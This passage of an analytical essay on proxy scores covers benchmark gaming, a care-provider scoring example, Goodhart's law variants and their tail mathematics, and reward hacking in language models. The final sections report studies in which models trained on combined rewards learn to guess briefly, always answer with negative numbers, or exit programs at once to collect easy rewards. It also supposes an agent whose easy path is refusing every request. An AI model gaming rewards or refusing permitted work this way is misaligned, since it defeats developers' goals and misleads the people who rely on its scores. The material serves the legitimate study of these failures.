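Something similar may have happened with libquantum, a program in the 2006 suite that SPEC's *462.libquantum* describes as a library for simulating a quantum computer. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) reports that compilers can optimise its inner loop, that its ratio varied more than the other programs', and that it had a large effect on the overall score for whole-number calculations. SPEC removed it from the 2017 suite. This is weaker evidence of gaming than matrix300, because libquantum was also unusually sensitive to the number of processor cores, and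 machines that did well on it didn't necessarily rank near the top.

*The AMD Rome Memory Barrier* (2022) explains that SPEC's 2017 suite still uses the geometric mean. SPEC eventually ruled that an Intel compiler had gamed the suite. The compiler sped up one program, xalancbmk, with an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of its code and data and would help few other programs. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites an estimate that this raised the overall score by up to 9%.

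A geometric mean of ten ratios rises by 9% when one program runs about 2.4 times as fast. One of the flagged results, for an xFusion server (SPEC, 2023), has a ratio of 449 for xalancbmk and an overall score of 282. If the optimisation raised the score by the full 9%, the ratio would have been about 190 and the score about 259 without it. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a server that used this compiler with one that had faster processors and a later compiler without the optimisation. The second server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but lower on xalancbmk.

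Even without gaming, the ratios are only proxies. SPEC modifies real programs so that they run the same way on every computer. *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU2026* (2026) compared the programs in the newest suite with the originals on one processor. SPEC's version of the database program SQLite ran 1.44 times as fast as the original, while its version of the chess program Stockfish ran 0.62 times as fast.

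### Hiding harm in an average

A care provider can also keep its average ethics score high while treating a few people atrociously. If 99 patients get an ethics score of 1 and one gets 0, the mean is 0.99. Because the ethics scores are averaged before being multiplied by efficiency and stability, the zero lowers the product by only 1% instead of reducing it to 0.

One possible remedy is to multiply the factors within each visit and then average the results, instead of averaging each factor first. For two factors X and Y, with E standing for the average over all visits,

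E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance between the efficiency and ethics scores, Cov(X, Y), is negative if the more efficient visits tend to be less ethical. A provider can exploit the fact that multiplying the average scores ignores this covariance.

Suppose every visit scores 0.5 for efficiency and 0.9 for ethics, and stability is always 1. The provider can raise a visit's efficiency to 1 by rushing and bullying the patient, but this lowers its ethics score to 0.3. The product for that visit falls from 0.45 to 0.30, so the visit is worse even by the formula's standard.

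| Share of patients bullied | None | A quarter | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Average ethics | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Product of the averages | 0.450 | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| Average of the visits' products | 0.450 | 0.413 | 0.300 |

When the inspector multiplies average scores, the provider gets its highest result by bullying a quarter of its patients. Multiplying the scores within each visit instead removes any gain from bullying. The two figures in the middle column differ by the covariance, −0.056.

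However, multiplying within visits rewards a provider for concentrating its failures on the same people. A provider that scores 0.7 on both efficiency and ethics at every visit gets 0.49 by either method. Another serves half its patients perfectly but neglects and mistreats the rest, scoring 0 on both factors with them. It gets 0.25 if the inspector multiplies averages but 0.50 if the inspector multiplies within visits. The better order therefore depends on which of these two kinds of provider is the greater danger.

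Multiplying within visits doesn't reveal the single atrocity either. If the 99 good visits are perfect in every respect, each has a product of 1 and the bad one has a product of 0, so the average is again 0.99. Taking the geometric mean over visits would give zero only if the bad visit scored exactly zero. If it scored 0.05 for ethics, the geometric mean of ethics over the hundred visits would be 0.97. An inspector who wants to know about that patient has to count such visits separately.

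### Changing what counts

According to Thomas and Uminsky, some English hospitals under pressure from waiting-time targets turned stretchers into "beds" by putting them in hallways. Providers can similarly change the definitions used in a product score.

An optimiser can raise the product by changing which patients the ethics score counts. Suppose B treats only five of its 100 patients properly, so its ethics score is 0.05. If it transfers 80 of the mistreated patients to a subcontractor's books, 20 remain and the score rises to 0.25. B's product is then 0.225, which is higher than A's, though nobody's treatment has changed.

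If efficiency is this year's output divided by last year's, a provider can raise its average score by varying its output. A provider with steady output scores 1 every year, while one that alternates between 100 visits and 50 scores 0.5 and 2, for an average of 1.25. Managers whose next target depends on their current output also have a reason to hold back. Thomas and Uminsky quote a maxim about Soviet production targets: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%".

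Redefining the worst possible conduct can change a ranking even when the new definition applies to everyone. Suppose the providers' association persuades the city to extend the ethics scale downwards to include forms of cruelty that no provider practises. The old zero becomes 0.5, and the best conduct still scores 1. A's ethics score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and B's from 0.05 to 0.525. Their products are now 0.288 and 0.473, so B ranks above A. The change looks like a stricter standard because the scale now covers more kinds of abuse.

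A floor can also be gamed. If the city counts every ethics score below 0.1 as 0.1, B's product is 0.09. B can then let its real ethics score fall from 0.05 to 0 without lowering the product. If the effort this saves raises B's stability from 0.9 to 1, the product rises to 0.10.

### Sacrificing what no factor measures

An optimiser can raise the product without changing the measurements or definitions if the score omits something valuable. If the score has no factor for companionship, a carer who stops talking to lonely patients to fit in more visits raises the product.

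*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem. The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. A robot, which stands for any AI agent, maximises a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L).

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute and raise the proxy. The proof requires only that the proxy be continuous and rise with each measured attribute. A product of positive factors meets this condition just as a sum does, so multiplying the scores doesn't prevent this outcome.

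How much the person loses depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. According to the second theorem, utility eventually drops below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. No attribute can go below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. As it improves revenue and engagement, it might pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility peaks at 20. It ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1, lower than at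 the start. The result is the same whether the proxy adds revenue and engagement or multiplies them.

Stopping at the peak would have helped. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce this kind of risk. But someone who sees only revenue and engagement can't tell when the system has reached the peak, because both are still rising.

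### Why not add the missing variables?

Designers should include a missing variable, such as diversity or well-being, when they know about it and can measure it easily. If a care provider saves money by not washing the bed linen, adding a cleanliness factor will probably get the linen washed.

But a variable is often missing because it is hard to measure. In the example, revenue is easy to measure, diversity is costly and well-being is extremely hard. Adding a poor measure of well-being would give the optimiser another number to fake. Including every variable also doesn't guarantee the right trade-offs between them, as the Human Development Index showed. In a product, any new factor can fall close to zero and then largely determine the score.

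There may also be too many variables to list. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that each software tool an AI agent uses adds at least one aspect of quality, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one tool to the next. If a fifth of the pairs do so, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 aspects to check and one with 20 tools has at least 58. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the proportion of aspects that evaluators can check falls towards zero as tools are added. This proportion counts every aspect equally, but a few aspects may account for most of the possible harm. A home-care service whose tasks hardly change from year to year also has less of a problem than an agent that keeps gaining tools.

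Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that don't require the proxy to include every attribute. One is to make the robot keep all the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They admit this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. The other is to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. They prove that this improves utility as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep the proxy up to date.

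SPEC does something similar when it occasionally replaces its test programs. It released new suites in 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026, so compiler writers had eleven years to study the 2006 programs and nine to study the 2017 ones.

### How a product divides effort

A product protects the factors it includes from neglect, as long as faking isn't possible. Suppose a provider has €90,000 to spend, and each of the three factors starts at zero and rises in proportion to the money spent on it. If the provider has already spent S euros on a factor, one more euro raises that factor, and therefore the product, by a fraction 1/S. The product is highest when this fraction is the same for all three factors, so the provider spends €30,000 on each.

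Prices don't affect how the provider splits its budget. If ethics becomes three times as expensive, the provider still spends €30,000 on it and gets a third as much. If the factors have exponents a, b and c, their shares of the budget are a, b and c, each divided by their total. Under an unweighted sum, the provider would spend everything on the cheapest factor until that factor reached its ceiling, then move on to the next cheapest.

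Suppose the provider can spend €1,000 to gain two points of efficiency, two points of stability or one point of real ethics (a point is still 0.01). It can also spend €1,000 on coaching patients to answer the ethics questionnaire favourably, which adds three points to reported ethics and none to real ethics.

| | Spending on efficiency, ethics, stability | Reported factors | Score | Real ethics |
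|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no coaching | €50,000, €0, €40,000 | (1.0, 0, 0.8) | 0.600 | 0 |
| Product, no coaching | €30,000 each | (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.108 | 0.3 |
| Product, coaching possible | €30,000 each | (0.6, 0.9, 0.6) | 0.324 | 0 |

To maximise the product, the provider spends a third of its budget on ethics, but it can spend that money on real improvement or on coaching, and it chooses whichever raises the ethics figure more cheaply. Once coaching is possible, the reported score triples and real ethics falls to zero. If coaching gets more expensive as the provider does more of it, the provider will do both, coaching until another euro would raise reported ethics just as much if spent on real improvement.

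Multiplying the scores can give providers a reason to fake ethics when adding them would not. If coaching added only 1.5 points per €1,000, a provider maximising the sum would ignore it, because points for efficiency and stability would still cost less. A provider maximising the product would spend €30,000 on coaching, because it would be a cheaper way to raise the ethics score than improving ethics.

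Audits make faking less attractive, but how much less depends on how the score determines payment. Suppose an auditor who catches the provider coaching patients sets its ethics factor to zero. Coaching triples the product, so if the city pays in proportion to the product, the provider can expect to earn more by coaching than by being honest unless the chance of getting caught is above two thirds. Coaching raises the geometric mean by only 44%, so if the city pays in proportion to that, a 31% chance of getting caught is enough to make honesty the better choice. Both formulas rank providers identically, but a city that pays by the score should prefer the geometric mean, at least on this point.

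### Paying for several tasks

Economists began studying the division of effort well before AI researchers did. The standard reference is a 1991 paper by Holmström and Milgrom. Wang and Huang summarise it as proving that agents with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

Wang and Huang apply this to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. If an evaluated aspect has true weight w and reward weight r, the agent gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, while an unevaluated aspect gets only (1 − λ)w.

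For example, suppose there are four equally important aspects, three of them are evaluated, and every w and r equals 1. Suppose also that quality is the square root of effort, so extra effort on an aspect has diminishing returns. Ideally, each aspect would get 25% of the effort. The unevaluated aspect gets about 21% when λ is 0.1 and about 8% when λ is 0.5. When λ is 1, it gets nothing, like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

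If weaker rewards lower λ, they would therefore reduce distortion. But the model keeps total effort fixed, so it can't show whether people would also work less. It also assumes that effort on one aspect never improves another. Hiring an extra carer might improve efficiency, kindness and companionship together, which is a reason to doubt Wang and Huang's claim that distortion is inevitable.

If an employer can measure all the tasks but needs them done together, paying for each one separately may be a mistake. MacDonald and Marx (2001) studied workers who prefer to specialise in one task when the employer needs both. In that case, pay should reward doing both well.

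Suppose a carer splits the day between paperwork and treating patients well, and the chance of succeeding at each task equals the share of the day spent on it. If each success earns €100, the carer can expect €100 in total however the day is divided, so even a slight preference for paperwork will make the carer do nothing else. If the employer instead pays €400 only when both tasks succeed, and the successes are independent, expected pay is €400 × s × (1 − s), where s is the share of the day spent on paperwork. This product is highest at half a day each, when the carer can again expect €100. However, the carer will succeed at both tasks on only one day in four, so pay will vary a lot.

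The joint bonus also makes cheating more profitable. Suppose the carer finds a way to fake good treatment that always works and takes a tenth of the day, leaving nine tenths for paperwork. Expected pay then rises from €100 to €190 with separate payments, and from €100 to €360 with the joint bonus.

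## Measurement error and selection: Goodhart effects in a product

The winner's score is usually too high even when nobody cheats. Suppose 100 carers all treat their patients equally well, and inspectors rate them correctly on average but make random errors. The carer with the highest ethics score is the one the inspectors overrated most. If the carers differ in how well they treat patients, the one with the highest score is probably both better than average and overrated. A product combines the errors of all its factors, so the winner has probably been overrated on several of them.

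### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the regressional variant. In its simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, and a regulator accepts only options that score above some threshold. The options that pass tend to have high noise as well as a high goal value. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", whatever inexact measure the regulator chooses.

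The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches options unlike those on which people checked the measure. Suppose a city bases its ethics factor on complaints because they track mistreatment well among carers who make five to ten visits a day. The highest products may come from carers who make 30 visits a day, whose patients barely know them and so rarely complain.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action stops the measure from tracking the goal. Well-run providers tend to keep complete care plans, so an ethics score might count those plans. If the city then pays a consultancy to write care plans for every provider, each provider's ethics factor and overall product rise, but patients get the same treatment as before.

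The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's, such as a provider that fakes its ethics score. An adversary can also exploit the other three variants without lying. For example, a company that has the city score 50 of its branches and then advertises the best result benefits from noise.

### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose inspectors' errors are proportional, so that a reading is as likely to be 10% too high when the true factor is small as when it is large. The measured product M is then the true product G multiplied by three errors. In natural logarithms, the errors add:

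log M = log G + e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

Let log G follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 across the options and an average of zero. Let the three errors follow independent bell curves, each with a variance of 1/3 and an average of zero. Together the errors have a variance of 1, so log M has a variance of 2, of which half is real and half is noise. For bell curves, the expected true value is the measured value multiplied by the real share of the variance:

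E[log G | log M = m] = m × 1/(1 + 1) = m/2.

An option with a measured log-score of +3 therefore has an expected true log-score of +1.5. In ordinary units, its measured product is 20 times that of a typical option, but its true product is probably nearer 4.5 times. The other 1.5 is luck, at 0.5 per factor, which means that the inspectors probably overrated each factor by about 65%. There is a lot of uncertainty about any single option. Of those measured at +3, 95% have a true product between 1.1 and 18 times the typical one. (The bell curves also require factors that have no ceiling or stay well below it.)

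Reporting the geometric mean doesn't help, because it divides the real and the lucky parts of the log-score by the same number. Unequal exponents can make the lucky share larger. Suppose each factor's true logarithm varies independently with a variance of 1/3, but ethics is hard to measure, so its error variance is 2/3, compared with 1/6 for each of the others. With equal exponents, half of a high log-score is real. If the designer doubles the exponent on ethics because it matters most, the true variance becomes 2 and the error variance 3, so only 40% is real.

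The exaggeration also grows with the number of options. The next table uses the first example, in which the three errors have equal variances.

| Options compared | Winner's measured log-score | Winner's true log-score | Highest true log-score available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

All figures are averages. A wider search is still worthwhile because it finds better providers, but the winner's product goes from about three times too high with ten options to about ten times too high with a thousand. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit for errors whose extremes are no more common than a bell curve's. With error variance v and K options, the winner's expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K). For 1,000 options and a variance of 1, the limit is 3.7, compared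 with 2.29 in the table. Going from a thousand options to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

A city can correct for luck by shrinking each score towards the average. This can change the order of the scores only if some are more precise than others. Suppose a small clinic scores +3 with error variance 1, while a large clinic, where inspectors saw many more visits, scores +2 with error variance 1/4. Their expected true log-scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6. The large clinic is probably better, although its measured product is less than 40% of the small clinic's.

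### A fixed error on a small factor

An error of fixed size matters more when the factor is small. An error of 0.05 is 100% of a true ethics score of 0.05 but about 8% of a true score of 0.6. Suppose each ethics reading is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, and the other factors have no error.

A harsh provider at (1.0, 0.05, 1.0) has a true product of 0.05, and a decent one at (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) has a true product of 0.09. The harsh provider's measured product is either 0.10 or 0, while the decent provider's is at most 0.0975. The harsh provider wins whenever the inspectors overrate it, which is half the time. If ten providers of each kind compete and the inspectors' errors are independent, a harsh one wins unless the inspectors underrate all ten harsh providers, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

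An equal-weight average would put the harsh provider first even without measurement error, at 0.68 against 0.47. Multiplication ranks the two correctly when the inspectors measure ethics perfectly, but an error of 0.05 is enough to undo that advantage when there are many providers. The city would do best to spend its inspection budget on high-scoring providers with a low ethics factor, because more precise measurement helps most there.

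A scale that stops at zero biases low scores upward. If the true score is 0.02, the low reading would be −0.03, but the inspectors record it as 0. The two possible readings are then 0.07 and 0, which average 0.035. Averaging the recorded scores from repeated inspections wouldn't remove this bias.

### Errors that factors share

One inspector often rates all three factors, and a charming manager may get a generous rating on each. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how such shared errors add up. They study panels of AI judges that rate the same answer, where the final score is the average of J judges' ratings. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

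σ² × [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J].

A product's log-score is the sum of the logarithms of its J factors. This sum is J times their average, so its error variance is J² times that of the average. With three factors, if each logarithm has error variance σ² = 1/3 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of the log-score is 1 + 2ρ.

| Correlation between errors, ρ | Total error variance | Expected true log-score at a measured +3 |
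|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

Negatively correlated errors help because they offset each other. For example, an inspector who mistakes time spent comforting patients for time spent on medical tasks may overrate efficiency and underrate ethics. In the first row, the errors cancel completely. Positive correlations are probably more common when one person gives all the scores.

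Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of a better answer, and the judges agree just as closely. The three factors have a similar problem, since high scores on all of them could mean that the provider is excellent or that its charm raised every score. Disagreement between factors is even weaker evidence of error than disagreement between judges, because a provider can be both kind and slow.

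Detecting an error that all the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure can look like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated.

### Why the tails matter

In a bell curve, large errors are extremely rare. Other distributions have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common, and this can change what happens under strong selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the model

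M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them. In most of their results, ξ is independent of G. They select the options with the highest M and look at the correlation between M and G within that group. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation goes to about zero, so further optimisation is useless. In the strong form it becomes negative, so further optimisation does harm.

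If the goal G and ξ are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero very slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off, which is the weak form.

The strong form appears when ξ follows a power law, with a density proportional to ξ^(−β) above some minimum. The expected goal rises at first, then falls, and eventually returns to the average for all options. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by a lot, and by more the higher the threshold is. For example, suppose β = 3.5 and only options that score above 10 are considered. An option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, while an option with a goal of 1 needs an error of only 9. The worse options therefore score higher on average, at 16.7 compared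 with 16.0.

A heavy tail in the goal has the opposite effect. If both the goal and the error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation at the top approaches 1.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why tails matter so much. If quality and error both follow bell curves, a very high total is more likely to come from two moderately high values than from one enormous value, so the top options have some real quality and some luck. With heavy tails, a very high total usually comes from a single enormous value. If error has a much heavier tail than quality, that value is almost always error.

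Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) state the theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*: if the error is independent of the goal and has a certain kind of heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic, although it is only as bad as choosing at random. An earlier appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, shows that selection can't do worse than that on average when the error is independent of the goal. A second theorem shows that if the error has sufficiently light tails, as a bell curve does, the expected goal rises without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit.

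### Which results apply to a product

Multiplying many independent errors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, meaning one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. (Three errors are too few to guarantee this, unless each is roughly log-normal already.) Log-normal distributions have heavy tails, so it is tempting to conclude that products suffer from catastrophic Goodhart effects. But this conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem requires the error to be independent of the goal. If E is the combined proportional error, then

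M = G × E = G + G(E − 1).

The discrepancy is G(E − 1), which grows with the true product G. The heavy-tail theorem therefore doesn't apply to the product, and neither do El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results for independent discrepancies.

They may apply to its logarithm, because log M = log G + log E, and log E is independent of log G if the proportional errors are independent of the true factors. Choosing products above a threshold is the same as choosing log-scores above the logarithm of that threshold, so the relevant tails are those of log E. The table assumes that log G follows a normal distribution with variance 1.

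| Distribution of log E | Expected true log-score as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, so E is log-normal | Rises without limit |
| Exponential with variance 1, so E follows a power law | Levels off at +1 |
| Power law | Eventually returns to the average, 0 |

Log-normal errors are thus the mild case for a product. In the middle row, large mistakes are already frequent, since a hundredfold overstatement is a tenth as likely as a tenfold one. Selection would become useless only if inspectors were occasionally wrong by factors of many thousands, which could happen if someone entered costs in the wrong unit.

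El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated log-normal errors, but they added the errors to the goal instead of multiplying the goal by them. The expected goal rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. They warn that the computation may be unreliable, and they couldn't analyse this case mathematically. Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers it, because log-normal errors have the required kind of tail and the simulated goal was bounded. The theorem implies that the expected goal must eventually return to its average, so the second rise was either temporary or an artefact of the computation.

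The limits in the table don't apply if every factor is capped at 1, because then neither the true nor the measured product can grow without bound. If the efficiency factor has no cap, the tails matter again.

The table also doesn't cover errors of a fixed size, because they are proportionally larger when a factor is small. When errors depend on the true value in this way, even light-tailed ones can make strong selection useless. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The measure is exact for options more than one standard deviation from the average, but has an error with a variance of 4 for the middling options. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling options with lucky errors, so the expected value of the goal among high scorers falls back to the overall average.

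Selection can do even more harm when the error has heavier tails where the goal is worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The harsh provider in the earlier example won for a similar reason, because the proportional error was largest where ethics was worst. Its ethics score, however, couldn't fall below zero.

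Mathematicians have since extended the classification to errors that depend on the goal. The outcome is benign if the goal's expected value still reaches its maximum, weak if it stays below the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers, and found scores consistent with light tails, although one set of results was ambiguous. Yet optimising hard against small reward models does make answers worse, so light tails alone are not much reassurance. Kwa and colleagues think the answers probably get worse because the errors depend on the quality of the answer.

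*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is plausibly the default for AI systems under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish the first claim, because a product with independent log-normal errors has no breaking point. The second claim is more convincing, because finding the breaking point would require knowing how the errors behave among options nobody has examined.

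### The product and its logarithm under uncertainty

A product and its logarithm rank known outcomes identically, but they can rank uncertain outcomes differently. Suppose option A has a certain product of 0.216, while a gamble has an even chance of a product of 0.5 or 0.02. The gamble has a higher average product than A, at 0.26, but a lower average logarithm, at log 0.1 compared with log 0.216. Its average geometric mean is also lower, at 0.53 compared with 0.6 for A.

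The disagreement also affects how the two clinics rank. The large clinic had the higher expected log-score, 1.6 against 1.5. But the true log-scores are uncertain, with a variance of 0.2 for the large clinic and 0.5 for the small one. The expected value of a log-normal quantity is exp(μ + s²/2), where μ is the mean of its logarithm and s² the variance. The expected true product is therefore exp(1.7), or 5.5 times the typical one, for the large clinic, and exp(1.75), or 5.8 times, for the small one. The small clinic has the higher expected product because its wider uncertainty includes a chance of a very large product.

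A city that maximises the expected product will thus sometimes favour providers it knows less about. One that maximises the expected logarithm of the product will avoid them, and may be too cautious. A provider with a 99.9% chance of a perfect score and a 0.1% chance of a zero has an expected product of 0.999, but its expected logarithm is minus infinity, so it ranks below a provider with a guaranteed product of 0.001. Choosing between the two criteria means deciding which gambles are acceptable, as in Keeney and Raiffa's method, and a ranking of known outcomes doesn't provide enough information to do that.

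### Neth's conditions for harm

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, maximising even a product of perfectly measured factors drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when this harms true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, Compactness, guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. It also excludes any utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

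Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every possible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best outcome, but it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

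Whether Actual Balance holds depends on how the omitted attribute enters the true goal. Suppose a city's score is efficiency × ethics × stability, but its true goal is that product multiplied by companionship, which can fall to zero. Every state without companionship is then worth zero, so Actual Balance holds whenever all four factors are above zero today. If the true goal is instead the sum of the four, large gains in the other three might outweigh the loss of companionship. Omitting a factor is therefore riskiest for people who multiply because they think every factor is essential.

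Actual Balance depends only on the order of the possible states by true utility, so it holds equally for a product, its geometric mean and its logarithm (with the logarithm of zero counted as minus infinity), even if they rank gambles differently.

The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The content recommender described earlier lowered total utility from 16 to 14.1 even though Actual Balance fails there, because with only one omitted attribute at zero the total could reach 17.3. The recommender does harm because it drives both omitted attributes to zero. Neth measures such losses in two ways. The total under the proxy is 5.9 below the best possible total of 20, and that difference is the most utility it would be worth giving up to measure and maximise true utility instead. The total is also 1.9 below the starting point.

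Neth defends Minimal Balance partly by comparing attributes to bargainers and arguing that a good deal wouldn't leave the unrepresented ones with nothing. The comparison is only a heuristic, and attributes, like factors, aren't people with claims. The more direct defence is that some omitted attributes matter a great deal.

All of these results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a related reason for restraint, proving that even with limited information about the true goal, there is a proxy that improves on present performance if the agent maximising it is weak enough. Neth suggests optimising a proxy only until true utility starts to fall, then looking for a better one. This requires knowing roughly whether things are getting better or worse, and knowing why. If patients fare worse during a flu epidemic, the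 city can't easily tell whether its score is the cause.

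## Language models trained on several combined rewards

People can more easily tell when pursuing a score has started to do harm if they can measure the true goal directly, as with maths questions that have known answers. Researchers training language models on such questions have seen a combined score rise while the answers got worse.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a simple rule, such as whether the final answer is right, or from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually want answers to be good in more than one way, such as both right and short, or both helpful and harmless. But the algorithm usually needs a single number for each answer,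 so developers combine the rewards, most often in a weighted sum.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, compares answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The absolute size of the rewards doesn't matter. If two of eight answers earn a reward and the rest earn nothing, those two each get 1.73, whether the reward was 1 or 0.001.

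### When the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple setup with two pass-or-fail rewards. The primary reward is for what the developers mainly want, such as correctness, and the auxiliary reward is for something easier, such as brevity. The language model has three possible behaviours. One is useless and earns neither reward, and we can call the other two guessing and reasoning.

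A guess is always brief and is correct with probability η. Reasoning produces a brief, correct answer with the same probability η. Otherwise, the answer is long and is correct with probability ρ. Here are the outcomes for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 when the combined score is the average of the two rewards.

| | Both | Brief only | Correct only | Neither | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.550 |
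| Reasoning | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.505 |

Guessing scores higher because it never fails to earn the brevity reward, while reasoning sometimes fails to earn either. In general, if f is the combined score, the expected advantage of guessing is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(one success) − f(no success)].

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and one success earns more than none. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of guessing then approaches 1 during training, even if the model mostly reasons at the start. The proof covers every symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards interchangeably) that scores one success higher than none and never lowers the score for an extra success. It assumes that each training step follows the average update exactly, without the randomness of real training.

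Guessing can be slow to displace reasoning. In a simulation with the values above, the model starts by reasoning 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Reasoning becomes more common at first, but guessing then replaces it and reaches 99% after about 10,000 steps. If the true goal weights correctness at 90% and brevity at 10%, reasoning scores 0.83 and guessing scores 0.19.

Whether the takeover is a failure depends on the true goal. Someone who values correctness and brevity equally should prefer guessing here, because it has the higher expected score. If the true weights are w for correctness and v for brevity, the takeover is a failure when ρw is greater than v. If an AI agent's ethics reward only checks that nobody gets hurt, the easy behaviour could be refusing every request.

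### Correctness collapses

Li and colleagues tested this on language models of different sizes. They measured pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts at a question is right. They gave one auxiliary reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The Qwen3-4B model reached a pass@4 of 0.634 when trained on correctness alone, but only 0.220 when they added the brevity reward. Its answers then averaged nine tokens, long enough for a bare guess.

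The untrained model had scored even lower, at 0.076. But its answers averaged 497 tokens and the limit was 512, so many were probably cut off. The model trained on correctness alone is therefore the better comparison.

Another auxiliary reward was for negative final answers, imitating a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the questions have negative answers. With the two rewards added together, Qwen3-4B answered every question with a negative number, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. Something similar happened in programming with a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Most of the programs exited immediately, and pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.593 for training on correctness alone.

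Giving the auxiliary reward less weight didn't work reliably. With 10% of the weight on negative answers, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If no answer in a group is correct, the only rewards are 0 and 0.1, and after the division the 0.1 counts as much as a 1 would have. Hard questions produce many such groups.

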